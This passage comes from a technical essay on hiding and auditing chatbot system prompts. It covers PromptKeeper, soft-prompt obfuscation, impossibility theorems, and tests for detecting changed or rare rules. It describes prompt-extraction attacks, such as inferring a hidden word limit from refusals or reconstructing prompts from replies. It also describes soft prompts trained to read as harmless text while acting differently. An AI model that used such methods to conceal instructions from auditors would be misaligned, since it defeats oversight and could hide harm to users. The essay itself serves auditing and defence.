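ln Pr[*r*ₗ₊₁ | prompt, question, *r*₁, …, *r*ₗ],

which is high when the secret prompt makes the reply likely. Beforehand, they work out how this average is distributed for replies generated with the prompt and for replies generated without it. If a new reply fits the first distribution too well, PromptKeeper treats it as a leak. A setting, normally 0.05, fixes the share of leaks that the test may miss.

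PromptKeeper then discards the reply and generates another with a dummy prompt, which has the same length as the real one but contains only general instructions. A refusal would be simpler but could reveal the secret. Jiang and colleagues show this with an email assistant whose prompt limits drafts to 100 words. An attacker asks the assistant to repeat the sentence "I draft at most 40 words", then tries other numbers. If the assistant refuses only when the number is near 100, the attacker learns the limit. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeats the sentence whatever the number.

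Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text that attackers extracted scored 91.0 out of 100 for similarity to the real prompt without a defence, and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. A model with no system prompt scored 73.2, so attackers gained almost nothing when PromptKeeper was in use. Attackers can also reconstruct a prompt from the answers to innocent questions such as "How can you help me?" PromptKeeper reduced this kind of leak less completely, lowering the score from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for a model with no prompt.

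PromptKeeper doesn't hinder an inspector, because the operator still has a readable prompt to hand over. But it can mislead an auditor who only has query access, because its filter is most likely to catch the replies that the prompt influences most, and the auditor sees generic replies instead. Those generic replies may also ignore the operator's safety rules, because the dummy prompt used to generate them doesn't include those rules.

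The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also takes a lot of computation if the system prompt changes from one message to the next, because it has to estimate the reference distributions again for each prompt.

### Who can use these methods

Soft-prompt obfuscation requires control over the model. *Just Ask* (2026) points out that ProxyPrompt needs the model's weights, gradient calculations and a way to insert vectors in place of text. Customers who use OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models through an application programming interface (API) have none of these and must supply their system prompts as text. An operator can therefore use it if it runs an open-weight model or builds its own. Others would have to wait for their provider to offer the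 technique, which Zhuang and colleagues suggest providers could do.

Hard prompts don't have this restriction once the operator has made them, because any service that accepts text will accept jumbled tokens. But searching for a hard prompt still requires access to a model's internals, and these are the prompts that contain revealing words like "pirate". An auditor is therefore most likely to find a thoroughly unreadable prompt in a product that runs on open weights or comes from the model's own developer.

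The methods also reduce quality more than their inventors' tests suggest. Yang and colleagues compared seven defences on prompts from real applications, including Pape and colleagues' method, PromptKeeper and SysVec, which represents the instructions as vectors inside the model (Cao, Li and colleagues, *You Can't Steal Nothing*, 2025). These three protected prompts better than added instructions to keep them secret, but made the applications less usable. Pape and colleagues had found almost no loss of quality, but they tested mostly prompts of about ten tokens. A commercial prompt of 30,000 characters has roughly 7,500 tokens and many separate rules to preserve.

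Yang and colleagues propose a different use of soft prompts. They keep the readable prompt, tell the model not to reveal it, and add a soft prompt that makes the model pay more attention to that instruction. They report that this protects the prompt about as well as Pape and colleagues' method and SysVec, with average usability more than 33% higher. If operators adopt this design, an inspector can read the instructions but not the soft prompt, which could also affect other behaviour.

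### Failed recovery is not proof of secrecy

A low recovery rate under existing attacks can be a poor guide to how well a defence will resist new ones. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) studied methods that scramble a user's message before sending it to a model in the cloud. Its attack recovered 73.5% of the tokens protected by one leading method, up from 26.2% for the best earlier attack. These methods protect users' messages and work differently from soft system prompts, so the figures don't carry over to soft prompts.

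Researchers have already gone beyond reading off the nearest words in a soft prompt. InSPEcT, a method introduced in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024), has the model describe what it computes while processing the prompt. These descriptions of the task were often accurate. The method also uncovered something an auditor would want to find, which was biased features in some prompts. These features tended to appear when the model's predictions were biased.

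Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text. They built 5,500 small classification tasks, trained a soft prompt for each, and taught the translator to name each task's categories from its soft prompt. On tasks it hadn't seen, the translator recovered 80% of the category names on average, while InSPEcT recovered none.

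The translations also contained plausible mistakes. For a soft prompt that sorted sentences into drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, the translator listed all five but added harp, cello and banjo. For one about medicines, it left out "antipyretic" and added "antiseptic". An auditor reading a translated list of forbidden subjects would likewise not know which entries were real. On a wider range of tasks, a model prompted with the translation kept only 32% of the soft prompt's performance.

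Some of what a soft prompt does may be hard to put into words. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a soft prompt that made a model solve mathematics problems more like a stronger one. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, mainly by making the weaker model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1%, even though they fairly described the soft prompt's main effect. The vocabulary words nearest to the soft prompt's vectors didn't reveal the effect either.

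An auditor may also be able to get the model itself to describe a soft prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a few handwritten requests worked well for this, in a setting that gives the researcher more control over the reply than a chat window does. Pape and colleagues sent their extraction queries through the ordinary chat format, so the failure of those queries doesn't rule out this approach.

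All these soft prompts were trained on a task or a behaviour, with no attempt to hide anything. The tools may work less well on ProxyPrompt, which trains the soft prompt to give a false description of itself. An auditor can use the tools' output as a list of things to test, but not as a transcript of the operator's instructions.

### Rare safety rules

A safety rule may matter in very few conversations. Suppose a system prompt tells a bot to give an emergency number if the user describes an overdose, and this happens in one message out of 5,000. If an operator draws 640 sample messages at random from real traffic, the probability that none of them mentions an overdose is

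(1 − 1/5,000)⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.88.

ProxyPrompt normally uses 100 samples, 80 of which guide the search, and for those 80 the probability is about 0.98. If no sample triggers the rule, a substitute that keeps the rule and one that drops it can have exactly the same loss, in which case the search does not favor the one that keeps it. The rule might still survive, for example because the soft prompt makes the model more cautious in general, but the method does nothing to ensure this.

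The test would probably miss the loss too. A random set of 160 test messages has about a 3% chance of including one about an overdose. Even if it included one, and the similarity score for that reply fell from 0.82 to 0.20, the average over all 160 would fall by only 0.004. Samples from a public set of trivia questions, such as those Pape and colleagues used, would be even less likely to contain the messages that matter to a particular product.

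Obfuscation can also lose a rule that applies late in a reply. Pape and colleagues' search compares only the first 15 tokens of each reply. If a prompt requires every answer about medicines to end with advice to see a pharmacist, that advice normally comes after those tokens. A pirate accent is an easier test because it shows from the first word of almost every reply.

Zhuang and colleagues' experiments with ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, suggest that this is a practical concern. A model may have to find an object, cool it in a fridge and put it somewhere else, which can take more than 50 steps. On this cooling task, the protected model kept 35% of its original performance with 100 samples, 70% with 200 and 85% with 400. On ordinary classification, 100 samples had been enough to keep nearly all of the original performance. Behaviour that depends on many different situations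 evidently needs more samples, though the experiment didn't include a safety rule.

They also tested a conditional rule, which told the bot to answer only "blue" if the user asked about its favourite colour. The bot followed it in all 60 combinations of prompt and model. However, they had added the rule in plain text after the obfuscated prompt, so the test doesn't show that a rule survives obfuscation. In another test, they obfuscated an image generator's whole prompt, including a commercial instruction about an invented phone brand. With the obfuscated prompt, the bot's replies were on average as similar to the reference replies as the original bot's, but this doesn't show whether it still followed the brand instruction.

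The colour test suggests a useful compromise in which an operator could obfuscate the commercially valuable parts of a prompt and leave the safety rules in plain text for an auditor to read. The auditor would still have to test the whole prompt, because the hidden part might contain an instruction that overrides a readable rule. The colour test didn't cover that case, since nothing in the hidden part of Zhuang and colleagues' prompts conflicted with answering "blue".

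If the operator insists on obfuscating everything, the auditor can ask for the original prompt and the sample messages as well. The original shows which rules have triggers, and the samples show whether the search covered those triggers. The auditor can then write new messages for each trigger and run them many times under both prompts, scoring each rule separately so that a failure isn't lost among thousands of ordinary replies.

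## Where the comparison between prompts and programs holds and where it fails

The results about hidden programs apply to a system prompt only as far as the prompt behaves like a program. In this comparison, the prompt is the source code, the user's message is the input, and the model is the interpreter, the software that reads and runs a program.

A model is software, so a model with a prompt *s* is a program *P*ₛ, whatever language the prompt is in. But the proof of the impossibility theorem uses a few unusual programs, so the theorem limits prompt obfuscation only if some prompt can make a model behave like one of them.

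### Prompts that can express any program

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They proved that for every function a computer can calculate, there is a prompt that makes this one transformer calculate it for inputs of any length.

The prompt is a list of simple instructions for an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The machine has a head on each tape, which reads and writes one cell at a time. One instruction moves a head one cell to the left, another writes a 1, and another jumps to a different instruction if the current cell contains a 0. The language has 23 tokens. The transformer writes down each step as it carries it out, and uses the earlier steps to work out what is on the tapes. For a calculation that takes a standard Turing machine *t* steps, the transformer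 writes at most about *t* log *t* steps.

Qiu and colleagues chose the model's weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic. They also simplified attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, so that only the top-scoring tokens get any. The written steps are essential, because without them a transformer of this kind can't even tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The proof therefore shows what the architecture allows, which may be much more than training produces.

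*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reports a system prompt that made a trained model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal system, one that can imitate any computer program. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reports the same result for another trained model, Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, with a system of 1,857 rules.

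Each rule replaces two symbols with one or two others. Software outside the model gives it the system prompt and the next two symbols of a long string, adds the model's answer to the end of the string, moves along by one symbol and calls the model again. The model receives only the prompt and two symbols each time, so testing it on all 1,857 rules covers every possible case. The researchers always took the most probable token, which removes chance from the replies.

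A trained model can therefore in principle run the programs from the impossibility proof, but very slowly. At one step per call and 100 calls per second, a program that needs a billion steps would take almost four months. In this arrangement, the program is also part of the string rather than the system prompt, which contains only the fixed rules.

We can learn little about ordinary prompts from these results. Lewandowski and colleagues showed that untrained networks with random weights are universal too. They trained a separate code to translate the symbols into inputs for which the network happens to produce the correct output. They conclude that training doesn't add computing power but makes a model easier to program in natural language. They also found it hard to get a trained model to compute precisely using natural-language instructions, and they used an automated trial-and-error search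 to find their own system prompt.

### Why threshold circuits don't settle the question

Another argument seems to connect the theorem directly to language models. Barak and colleagues proved that unobfuscatable programs exist even within TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits that use threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. As the input grows, the number of layers stays the same and the number of gates grows only polynomially. The proof assumes that it is hard to factor products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Under that assumption, Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had shown how to build pseudorandom functions in TC⁰, and the rest of the counterexample also fits in TC⁰.

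Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers also belong to TC⁰ if the numbers inside them have at most about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. A transformer with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2*c*)*d*,

where *c* is the depth of a circuit that adds up the numbers. The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) still uses this result as the standard limit on such models.

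The theorem gives only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. It places every function they compute in TC⁰, but they may compute only some of the functions in that class. The unobfuscatable programs are also in TC⁰ but may not be among those functions, so the theorem does not show that transformers can run them.

Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer by hand with 2*d* layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth *d* written out in its input. The unobfuscatable circuits could serve as prompts for this model, so if the factoring assumption holds, no method can give all of its prompts virtual black-box protection. This doesn't show that a commercial model could follow such a prompt, because training might never produce weights like those of the hand-built model.

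The upper bound also covers only a single pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude models that use their own previous output, as every chatbot does when it writes a reply. These intermediate outputs make Qiu and colleagues' transformer universal, but an inspector who runs the model can read all of them, so it is poorly suited to keeping secrets.

### The two programs in English

The proof uses a program *C* that contains a secret input and a secret output, and a program *D* that tests whether another program turns one into the other. As system prompts they might look like this:

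- *C*: "If the message is exactly plum-4471, reply heron-9026. Reply 0 to any other message."
- *D*: "The message contains instructions for another assistant. Work out how that assistant would answer plum-4471. Reply 1 if the answer would be heron-9026, and 0 otherwise."

In a serious version, each code would be something like 32 random hexadecimal digits, since short codes are easy to guess.

If someone uses *D* as the system prompt and sends the text of *C* as the message, a capable model should reply 1. If they send "Reply 0 to every message" instead, the model should reply 0. So far the English version works like the original, but it achieves nothing, because anyone who can paste the text of *C* can read both codes in it.

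The theorem concerns someone who holds only obfuscated versions, *C*′ and *D*′. Suppose both are strings of jumbled tokens, and the holder uses *D*′ as the system prompt and sends *C*′ as the message. If these were ordinary programs, the answer would have to be 1, because *D*′ would treat every input as *D* does, and *C*′ would work wherever it was run.

With prompts, both steps are doubtful. In methods like that of Pape and colleagues, *D*′ matches *D* only on a sample of messages, which is unlikely to include anything like *C*′. Even the original *D* might fail. *C*′ makes the model behave like *C* when used as the system prompt, but here it is part of a user's message. The model would have to predict what it would do if this gibberish were its instructions, and it has no command for running one prompt inside another. It might call the message meaningless, or obey *C*′ and reply 0. If *C*′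 is a soft prompt, the holder can't type it into a message at all, though an inspector with the model could insert its vectors into the message.

An operator could repair the construction by giving *D* a tool that starts a second copy of the model. *D* would load *C*′ as that copy's system prompt, send it plum-4471 and check the reply. This would work for every *C*′ that behaves like *C*, as in the original proof. But an inspector would see plum-4471 in the call to the second copy and would no longer need the proof.

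The English version also fails because queries might reveal much more than they do in the proof. Queries to *C* and *D* reveal almost nothing, because both programs output zeros unless somebody guesses a secret. A language model with the same instructions might reveal them when a user asks it to repeat its prompt. If it does, there may be very little difference between holding the code and sending queries, and the proof depends on that difference.

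### Approximate copies

An obfuscated prompt usually makes the model behave *almost* as the original did, whereas the basic theorem is about exact copies. Barak and colleagues extended it to approximate ones, but they defined "approximate" strictly. For every input *x*, the obfuscated program must satisfy

Pr[*O*(*P*)(*x*) = *P*(*x*)] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over the obfuscator's random choices. The obfuscator may make occasional mistakes, but there can't be any input that it usually gets wrong. For the programs they construct, someone who holds such a copy can recover the original code with probability at least 1 − ε*p*(*k*), where *k* is the length of the secrets and *p* is a fixed polynomial.

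The proof had to change to allow for obfuscated programs that sometimes give wrong answers. In the original attack, the holder works through *C* gate by gate and sends encrypted bits to *D*. Those bits depend on the obfuscated *C*, so a malicious obfuscator could make *D* answer exactly those requests wrongly. In the new version, the holder sends only fresh random encryptions. Each request then falls into one of 64 kinds, one for each combination of two bit values and one of 16 logical operations, and the chance of a wrong answer is at most 64ε per request.

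Prompt obfuscators aim only for agreement on sampled messages, which is a much weaker standard. Suppose a program *Z* outputs zeros whatever the input. With 128-bit inputs, *Z* agrees with *C* on all but one of 2¹²⁸ inputs, so a search that compares outputs on a sample would almost certainly rate *Z* as highly as *C*. *Z* also hides both secrets perfectly, because it doesn't contain them. Barak and colleagues give a similar example. A program that checks digital signatures rejects almost everything a tester could send it, so a program that rejects everything would count as a good copy by this standard.

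They left open whether a general obfuscator could exist under the weaker standard. In 2013, Nir Bitansky and Omer Paneth showed that it could not, assuming the existence of trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that a secret key makes easy to reverse. They constructed programs that no method can obfuscate, even if the obfuscated version has to agree with the original on only slightly more than half of all inputs, chosen uniformly at random. They needed new programs because *Z* is such a safe substitute for *C*.

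The impossibility results therefore still apply to prompt obfuscators that only approximate the original prompt's behaviour. But Bitansky and Paneth's programs are as specialised as the earlier ones, and customers don't send uniformly random messages. An auditor has more reason to worry about the *Z* problem, because a substitute prompt can conceal a rarely triggered rule by dropping it, along with any protection the rule gave users.

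### Random replies

It doesn't matter for the theorem that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, while *C* and *D* always give the same output for the same input. Barak and colleagues describe a natural definition of obfuscation for randomised programs that take an input. The obfuscated program must give each possible output with the same or nearly the same probability as the original, and the person with query access receives random answers drawn from the original's distribution. Programs like *C* and *D* are a special case, so an obfuscator for all randomised programs would have to work on them too, and none can.

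"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" constructs unobfuscatable encryption schemes, including some that use fresh random bits for every message. An attacker who has the program can choose those bits, which makes the program deterministic, and then use the same attack that works on deterministic programs. An inspector who has a model can likewise make its output deterministic by fixing the random seed or always taking the most probable token.

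The impossibility results leave a gap only for programs that take no input and just produce samples, where they rule out a strong form of obfuscation but not a weaker one. This gap doesn't help someone who wants to hide a chatbot's prompt, because a chatbot takes messages as input.

### One model of fixed size

Terms such as "polynomial" and "negligible" describe what happens as programs grow. Barak and colleagues warn that treating program sizes as constants would make their notion of obfuscation trivial. A deployed model has a fixed number of weights and a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict a vendor's claim to have an obfuscator for the prompts of one particular model.

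The proof does contain concrete procedures, though, and we can estimate how long they would take. To recover secrets from a prompt with the gate-by-gate method, the holder would have to treat the whole model as part of the circuit. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. If each takes about 500 gates, a token takes 8 × 10¹² gates. The method sends one request per gate, so at 1,000 requests per second it would take about 250 years to process one token. The attack is efficient in theory because its running time grows only polynomially, but it is too slow for any auditor to use.

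The same caution applies to the limits on transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their bound holds only for sufficiently long inputs, and that a real model may easily solve short versions of problems it cannot solve in general. The bound therefore does not show that a particular chatbot is too weak to run a short version of *C* and *D*.

### Reading a prompt without running it

The remaining differences come from the use of natural language. Operators write prompts in a language that people already use to give each other instructions, so an auditor who receives a plain prompt can usually understand it at once. For example, an auditor doesn't need to run a model to understand WhatsApp's instruction that its chatbot not recommend a regulator. Programmers write code mainly for a machine to execute, and a reader often has to trace it step by step to find out what it does.

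Withheld prompts are a simpler problem than hidden code because the secrecy of a readable prompt depends entirely on nobody seeing it. If a regulator can demand the text, the secrecy ends. By contrast, a program's owner can hand over the full source code and still leave the regulator with months of work to understand it.

Even when a prompt is in plain text, reading it shows only what the operator asked for, and the reader needs tests to find out what the model does. A prompt of 30,000 characters can contain dozens of conflicting rules, and a reader may not be able to tell which one the model will follow.

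### Triggers that people can guess

The impossibility proof relies on secrets that nobody can guess, but ordinary instructions tend to be guessable because they have to apply to what customers write. For example, an operator who wants its bot to avoid legal questions needs a trigger such as the mention of a lawyer, and customers will mention lawyers without knowing any secret code.

Natural-language triggers are also broad. A program that looks for the word "lawyer" may miss "solicitor", but a language model with an instruction about lawyers will probably react to both, and perhaps to "I'll see you in court". A tester therefore only has to find the subject, not the exact wording.

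Suppose a tester lists 2,000 subjects that a company's customers might raise and writes five messages about each. If a trigger concerns one of these subjects and responds to half of the messages about it, independently, the chance that all five miss is

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%.

Sending the 10,000 messages takes less than three hours at one per second. No obfuscator can prevent this search, because a model given the obfuscated prompt must still respond to the same messages.

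A tester can set off a trigger without noticing it. If a bot begins to insult people who mention lawyers, the tester will see it immediately, but a reply that leaves out the name of a regulator may look normal, and the tester has to know what a complete answer would contain to notice the omission. One way to check is to send the same messages to the model without the system prompt and compare the replies.

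Rules that combine conditions take longer to find. If a rule applies to one of 2,000 subjects and only to users in one of 200 countries, there are 400,000 combinations, and testing each with five messages would take 23 days at one message per second. An operator can also make a rule depend on something outside the message, such as the date or the type of account. A tester with only a chat window may be unable to change these, but an inspector with the prompt and the model can set them freely.

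This search would miss a long random code used as a trigger, but such a trigger is much better suited to a secret back door than to a policy towards customers.

### Asking the model about its instructions

A user can't ask an ordinary program how it works unless a programmer has built in that feature. But a language model receives the operator's instructions and the user's question as one sequence of text, so a user can ask about the instructions and may get a correct answer.

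A model can answer questions about its system prompt, which makes the prompt easier to learn from queries than the programs in the theorem's proof. The answers aren't reliable, though, since the model may make mistakes or repeat a decoy prompt. A reply is evidence about the prompt, whereas a correct decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code, produces a version of the program.

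### The same text can produce different behaviour

A programming language normally has a specification, so two correct interpreters should give the same result for the same program. English has no such specification. A model's training determines how it responds to an instruction, so another model may respond differently to the same one.

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) summarises several early examples of models not responding to what a prompt says. Models had trouble with negated requests, such as a request for an *incorrect* example. When a prompt contained a few worked examples, researchers could often replace the written instruction with irrelevant text, or give the examples random labels, with little loss of performance. These findings date from 2022 and 2023, and such failures are probably rarer in current models. The findings show why an auditor can't treat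 a sentence in a prompt as a description of what the model does. For example, a sentence that forbids medical advice is evidence of the operator's intention, but the bot may give the advice anyway.

A model can also behave as though it had an instruction that appears nowhere in its prompt. For example, a bot may avoid naming regulators because of its training. If an operator changes the model but keeps the prompt, an earlier audit of the bot's behaviour no longer applies.

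### Soft prompts that read as something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far a prompt's apparent text can differ from its function. They read each soft prompt by replacing every vector with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, a method Pape and colleagues later used in one of their attacks. Khashabi and colleagues asked whether someone could choose the resulting text.

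They trained each soft prompt to solve a classification task while staying close to a text they had picked. The search minimised

task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text,

where the distance is the average squared distance between the prompt's vectors and those of the chosen words. A larger γ makes the text match better but can lower accuracy, and they mostly used γ = 0.01. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. They tried 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences, and repeated each run three times.

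| Task | Accuracy with no chosen text | Accuracy with a chosen text | Word overlap with the chosen text (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews, but its nearest words looked like a line of computer code. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than those with irrelevant words. Both groups were about 1.5% less accurate than prompts with no chosen text.

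This works because many different vectors have the same nearest word, which leaves room to search for ones that have a different effect. Very short prompts leave too little room. The overlap was below 60 with four tokens but almost perfect with 14 or more. Larger models made the deception easier. On the simpler film-review task, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2% with the largest (1.5 billion).

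Khashabi and colleagues describe how a company could exploit this. It sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows customers the nearest words, which describe a fair procedure, while the prompt discriminates against a minority. A customer who tests it on a few applications may not notice the discrimination, particularly if none comes from that group. An auditor should therefore give no weight to a soft prompt's reassuring nearest words, since the operator may have chosen them.

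The evidence is limited because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the tasks had between two and six possible answers. Making a prompt with many rules look like another document might be harder. When the overlap was imperfect, the wrong words were sometimes clues to the real task. In one film-review prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and in one news prompt the word "Category" appeared where it didn't belong. The experiment also didn't test more advanced ways of translating soft prompts into text.

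### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Hard prompts can also separate text from function. Melamed and colleagues took 100 ordinary requests and had Vicuna-7B, an open model, write 100 replies to each. For each request, they then searched for another prompt that made those replies as likely as possible, using the same token-replacing algorithm that Pape and colleagues later used. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess each request from the replies.

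For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The search found a jumble that included "Produ", "cation of stars" and "efect". Melamed and colleagues measured how much the distribution of replies differed from the original using KL divergence, which was 4.4 for the jumble and 16.3 for GPT-4's question. Searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion found a closer match than the suggestion itself for 92% of the requests.

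A person would consider GPT-4's question much closer in meaning. The measure is sensitive to wording, so a question can score badly if the answer it leads to is equally good but opens differently. An auditor could therefore reproduce a prompt's behaviour with unreadable text that doesn't describe the prompt, while a readable reconstruction that describes it well may not reproduce its behaviour exactly.

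The unreadable prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original request. The table shows how many of the 100 prompts received the top rating.

| Model | Prompts with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

An operator could therefore search for a jumbled prompt on an open model and use it with a commercial model whose internals the operator can't see. The results would be unreliable, since even the best model in the table failed to give a fully faithful answer to a quarter of the prompts. The differences between models show how much a prompt's function depends on its interpreter. The prompts tested were single requests of about a sentence, and the search sometimes failed to find a good match, so the experiment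 doesn't show that the method would work for a long system prompt.

Many of the jumbled prompts still contained words that hinted at the original, such as "aerate soil" in the substitute for a question about aerating soil. Adding a penalty to make the prompts more fluent worsened their match with the original.

### How much of the gibberish matters

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such prompts token by token. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, an open model not trained to follow instructions. They recorded how the model continued passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They kept 208 successful prompts. One that made the model write "attack the body's own tissues" contained the words "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they".

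They first deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. At least one token could be deleted from 73.2% of the prompts, and these prompts lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. The search always has to fill ten places, so some tokens are probably padding. Next, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one replacement that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds and seemed to act as filler, while others could be replaced only by a few words, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

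Melamed and colleagues had found that unreadable prompts depend on nearly all of their tokens, even more than ordinary prompts do. The two results are compatible because Melamed and colleagues used only one replacement for every token, a marker for an unknown word. A token that can't be replaced by that marker may still have other replacements.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also marked the tokens that looked important to them after reading the prompt and the continuation. These tokens had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the others. People can therefore pick out many of the tokens that matter, at least when they already know what the model wrote. The main experiments gave similar results on five other models, including one trained to follow instructions.

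An auditor who holds an obfuscated hard prompt could use the same procedure, deleting or replacing one token at a time, running the model on a fixed set of messages, and looking closely at the tokens whose deletion or replacement changes the replies. The last token deserves less attention in a system prompt than it did in this experiment. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that it could almost never be replaced, but in their tests the model's continuation came directly after it, whereas in a chatbot the user's message comes in between.

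## What auditors can find by questioning a system and by examining its internals

An auditor with only query access can see the system's replies but not its prompt. Sometimes the model repeats its instructions, as it did in most of the applications Yang and colleagues tested. Otherwise, the auditor has to infer them from ordinary answers.

### Reconstructing a prompt from ordinary replies

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes output2prompt, a model that takes many replies from one system and generates the prompt that probably produced them. The method doesn't require asking the system for its instructions, so an operator can't stop it by blocking such requests. According to *PTP* (2026), it needs several replies to the same hidden prompt and mostly recovers the prompt's meaning, seldom its exact wording. The meaning is often enough for an auditor. If a reconstruction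 of WhatsApp's note read "avoid sending users to outside authorities", the auditor would know what to test, though a regulator couldn't quote it as the company's own words.

Exact wording is easier to recover from the model's token probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) presents a method that uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens over several steps of a reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, each step gives about 128,000 probabilities, but the model computes them all from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a researcher can compress them to about that size without losing information. The method recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, in one case raising the rate from 17% to 60%. Nazir and colleagues describe hidden system prompts as harder to recover, though they report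 strong results on those too. Few chat products show users any probabilities, so an outside auditor can rarely use this method.

Neither method can recover anything that has no effect on the outputs it analyses, such as a stated reason that never changes a reply. Similarly, a rule about lawyers has little effect on answers about phone settings, so it would be hard to recover from them. But obfuscating the prompt may offer little protection. An obfuscated prompt produces nearly the same replies as the original, so a method that uses only replies should give a similar reconstruction for both.

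### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

An auditor may already have a prompt, for example because the operator submitted it for review, and want to know whether the live system uses it. Levin and colleagues devised a statistical test for this in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), originally to help owners of prompts catch people who copied them. The auditor runs the submitted prompt on the same model and compares its replies with those of the live system. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the steps:

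1. Ask both systems the same *n* questions, *k* times each.
2. Convert every reply into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors for each system and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, pool the 2*k* replies, divide them at random into two groups of *k*, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
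5. Find the share of random divisions whose similarity is as low as the real one or lower. This share is the p-value. If it is below 0.05, conclude that the prompts differ.

If both systems use the same prompt, their replies are interchangeable, so the real division should look like a random one. The test needs enough replies to work. With one question and three replies from each system, there are only 20 ways to divide the six replies between the systems. Swapping the two groups leaves their similarity unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however different the systems are. With five such questions, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible divisions.

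Kröger and Barkett used the test to detect changes to a system prompt. They compared neutral prompts with biased ones on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and included pairs of identical prompts to measure false alarms. They also tested Grok 4 with its published prompt and a modified version. Each experiment used only five questions. The table shows their total results across models.

| Change to the prompt | Changes detected | False alarms |
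|---|---|---|
| A religious viewpoint | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Unstated sympathy for a conspiracy theory | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian values added to Grok 4's prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most relevant to hidden instructions because those prompts told the model to let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it, and the questions were about general matters such as economic inequality. The Grok result is weaker than it looks because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one modified version, so they detected the same change 37 times.

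All these changes affected the model's general outlook. If an operator adds a rule about lawyers to the reviewed prompt and none of the five questions concerns a legal dispute, the replies may not change. The test would then return "insufficient evidence" of a difference, which doesn't show that the prompts are the same. To prove which prompt is running, an operator needs other methods, such as attestation.

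The test can also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even a typing error in the prompt can cause a detectable change, so an auditor who gets a positive result still has to find out whether the difference matters. If an auditor tests an unchanged system once a week at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce that chance to about 5%.

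### How many conversations it takes to find a rare rule

Now suppose the auditor has no prompt to compare and is looking for an unknown instruction. If a rule takes effect in a fraction *p* of conversations, the probability that *n* random conversations all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once, the auditor needs this to be 0.05 or less, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − *p*)) ≈ 3/*p*.

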